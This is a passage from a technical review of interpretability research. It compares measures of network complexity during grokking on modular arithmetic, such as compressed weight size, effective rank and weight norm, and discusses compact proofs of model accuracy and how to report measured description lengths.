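In the XOR task, the number rose from 15 to 20 after the network had generalised, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can treat the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case or as two. That would give three or four cases for each of the five digits, and so 15 or 20 in total, but they didn't inspect the network to check this.

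This measure stays the same if we reorder the hidden units or make any other invertible change to the layer's coordinates that the next layer undoes, because such changes map straight lines to straight lines. But adding the same nonlinear function to every output score can change the measure, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. The choice of layer also matters, since only the first hidden layer showed the gradual decline. A low value isn't evidence of a learned rule, because untrained networks start out nearly linear.

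In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, and measured each network by compressing its weights with the same codec.

1. Keep only the largest singular components of each weight matrix, if this takes fewer numbers than the matrix.
2. Round every number to a multiple of one step size, which is the same for all layers.
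3. Compress the result with bzip2, a general-purpose compressor.

An automatic search tries different cut-offs and step sizes and keeps the smallest file whose loss differs from the original network's by less than a tolerance. The main results use a tolerance of 1.

In networks trained with their regulariser, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed files stayed large. A weaker codec would have hidden the rise and fall. With bzip2 alone, the size hardly changed during training, and the files were 30 to 40 times as large as with the full codec. With rounding but no singular components, the files were about twice as large as with the full codec, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

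The regulariser penalises the entropy of the singular values, which encourages the structure that the codec exploits, so the training method causes some of the fall in size. The tolerance is also generous, since a loss of 1 nat corresponds to giving the correct answer a typical probability of 37%. But the rise and fall in size persisted at other tolerances.

The norm of the weights is a simpler measure. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) examined 14 training runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising. The norm was lower at generalisation in all 14, with a median ratio of 0.42. Musat proves that, for looped transformers, minimising the norm becomes an optimal form of compression as tasks grow more complex. But the norm doesn't always fall. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks with one hidden layer, the norm of the first weight matrix rose from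 726 to 1,040 after the network had learned to add.

These measures differ in how they handle equivalent weights. Effective rank, in the third row, is Mehendale and Chopra's main measure. It is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1.

| Measure | Equivalent weights that give the same value | Equivalent weights that can change it | Basis used |
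|---|---|---|---|
| linear mapping number | any invertible change of the measured layer's coordinates | a shift of all output scores | the output scores |
| compressed size | none guaranteed | reordered, rescaled or rotated weights | singular vectors |
| effective rank | reordered or rotated weights | rescaled or stretched weights | singular vectors |
| weight norm | reordered or rotated weights | rescaled or stretched weights | none |

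Rotations and reordering don't change the singular values, but they can change the compressed size because rounding and bzip2 both act on individual entries. Rescaling may be less of a problem in practice than the table suggests. Among equivalent parameter settings, weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, so training with it for a long time should bring networks close to a standard scale. None of the four measures searches for a Fourier basis.

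The measures also change at different times. Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers, which memorised their training data within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the ReLU units fell fastest about 900 steps after the networks reached that accuracy. The linear mapping number, by contrast, fell before generalisation. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to treat "complexity" as a single quantity.

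In the transformers, effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that generalised and by only 15 to 23% in those that memorised. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that such a fall is the central mechanism behind grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested this for rank by limiting the rank of a matrix from the start of training. This requires writing the matrix as a product of two factors, which itself changes training, so they compared it with a full-rank matrix written the same way. Limiting the matrix that feeds the ReLU units never made the average network generalise sooner, and limiting the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising at all. In these networks, low rank seems to result from generalising rather than cause it.

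### Testing an explanation with a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test explanations of a network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. Wu and colleagues later used this kind of test on networks trained on S₅.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. A proof based on this explanation can skip most of the 16.8 million inputs, but it must use worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves out.

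| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| analyse the paths through the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| also simplify the query–key matrix to low rank | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions were true. This count plays a similar role to description length. Proofs that used more of the explanation left fewer free numbers and were mostly shorter, but they gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models whose query–key matrix was closer to the rank-one form the explanation assumes.

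In the combined query–key matrix, the largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest, so a rank-one approximation is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the factors of this matrix separately and assumed that the errors combine in the worst possible way, their proof's guarantee became useless. They suspect that in many networks the errors don't build up in practice, but that there is no short explanation of why.

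Compact proofs address the decoder objection by design. Wu and colleagues give their checking program both the network and an explanation. The program must return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is false, so an explanation can't simply assert that the network is accurate. They also found that a common alternative test, altering parts of the network and observing the effects, was less discriminating. Stander and colleagues had used this test to support their coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the explanation can't fit, the effects went in the same direction.

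For addition modulo 59, *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains a hidden layer as an approximation to an integral, in which each unit contributes the area of one rectangle. Without running every input, the paper proves upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the approximation's relative error, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 1 is informative, but the actual errors are only 0.03 to 0.05, so the proof leaves much of the approximation's accuracy unexplained.

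As with compression, success is stronger evidence than failure, because a loose bound may only mean that the proof was clumsy. The method is also hard to scale up because researchers have so far written these proofs by hand (*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, 2026).

### Reporting a measured length

Suppose an experimenter compares a network that adds modulo 113 with a memorising control. Each network has 512 ReLU units and applies the same incoming weights to both input numbers, so each unit has 113 incoming and 113 outgoing weights. Both networks train on the same 3,830 pairs, 30% of the total. The control's labels are random numbers from 0 to 112, which the experimenter draws after fixing the codec. A report could then give the following details, which are the same for both networks.

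| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Codec | Each weight vector is a sum of waves or a list of 113 weights, whichever is shorter. The format and number of waves take 6 bits. Each wave takes 6 bits for its frequency and 8 each for its amplitude and phase. A listed weight takes 8 bits. |
| Symmetries removed | The scale of each unit described by waves, by setting one amplitude to 1, and the order of the units, by bits-back coding |
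| Bases searched | 16 agreed transforms across the labels |
| Bits charged | 4 for the choice of transform, plus the coded weights; the size of the shared decoder appears separately |
| Error allowed | At most 0.1 bits of extra training loss per pair |

If the addition network's units follow single waves as closely as those that He, Wang and colleagues found at p = 23, each unit can be described with two waves. These take 2 × 28 bits, minus 8 for the amplitude set to 1, or 48 bits per unit and 24,576 for all 512 units. Leaving out the order of the units saves 3,875 bits, and specifying the transform adds 4, for a total of 20,705 bits. Someone would still have to run the compressed network to check that it stays within the allowed error.

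The control's labels contain 26,121 bits. If the control originally fits them almost perfectly, the allowed error leaves at most 383 of these bits for the sender to transmit separately, so the control's length is almost certainly at least about 25,700 bits. The true length is probably much greater, and could reach about 930,000 bits if no transform helps.

The details in the table can decide the comparison. If the codec also encoded the order of the units, the addition network would take 24,580 bits, only slightly less than the control's minimum. With 16 bits for each amplitude and phase, it would take 32,993 bits even without the order, and the experimenter would need the control's measured length to tell the two apart. On the other hand, building in the rule that a unit's two waves share a frequency and that the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one would save another 7,168 bits. If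 the experimenter thought of the rule only after looking at the weights, the reported length should also include the rule itself, perhaps a few hundred bits.

A second control is a network trained on the true sums that has memorised them but not generalised. The labels give no useful lower bound on its code length, because a nine-character program produces them all, so the length has to be measured. DeMoss and colleagues' networks without regularisation memorised in this way, and their files stayed large. The report should also give each compressed network's accuracy on pairs outside the training set, because a code can stay within the allowed training error and still lose the part of the network that generalises.
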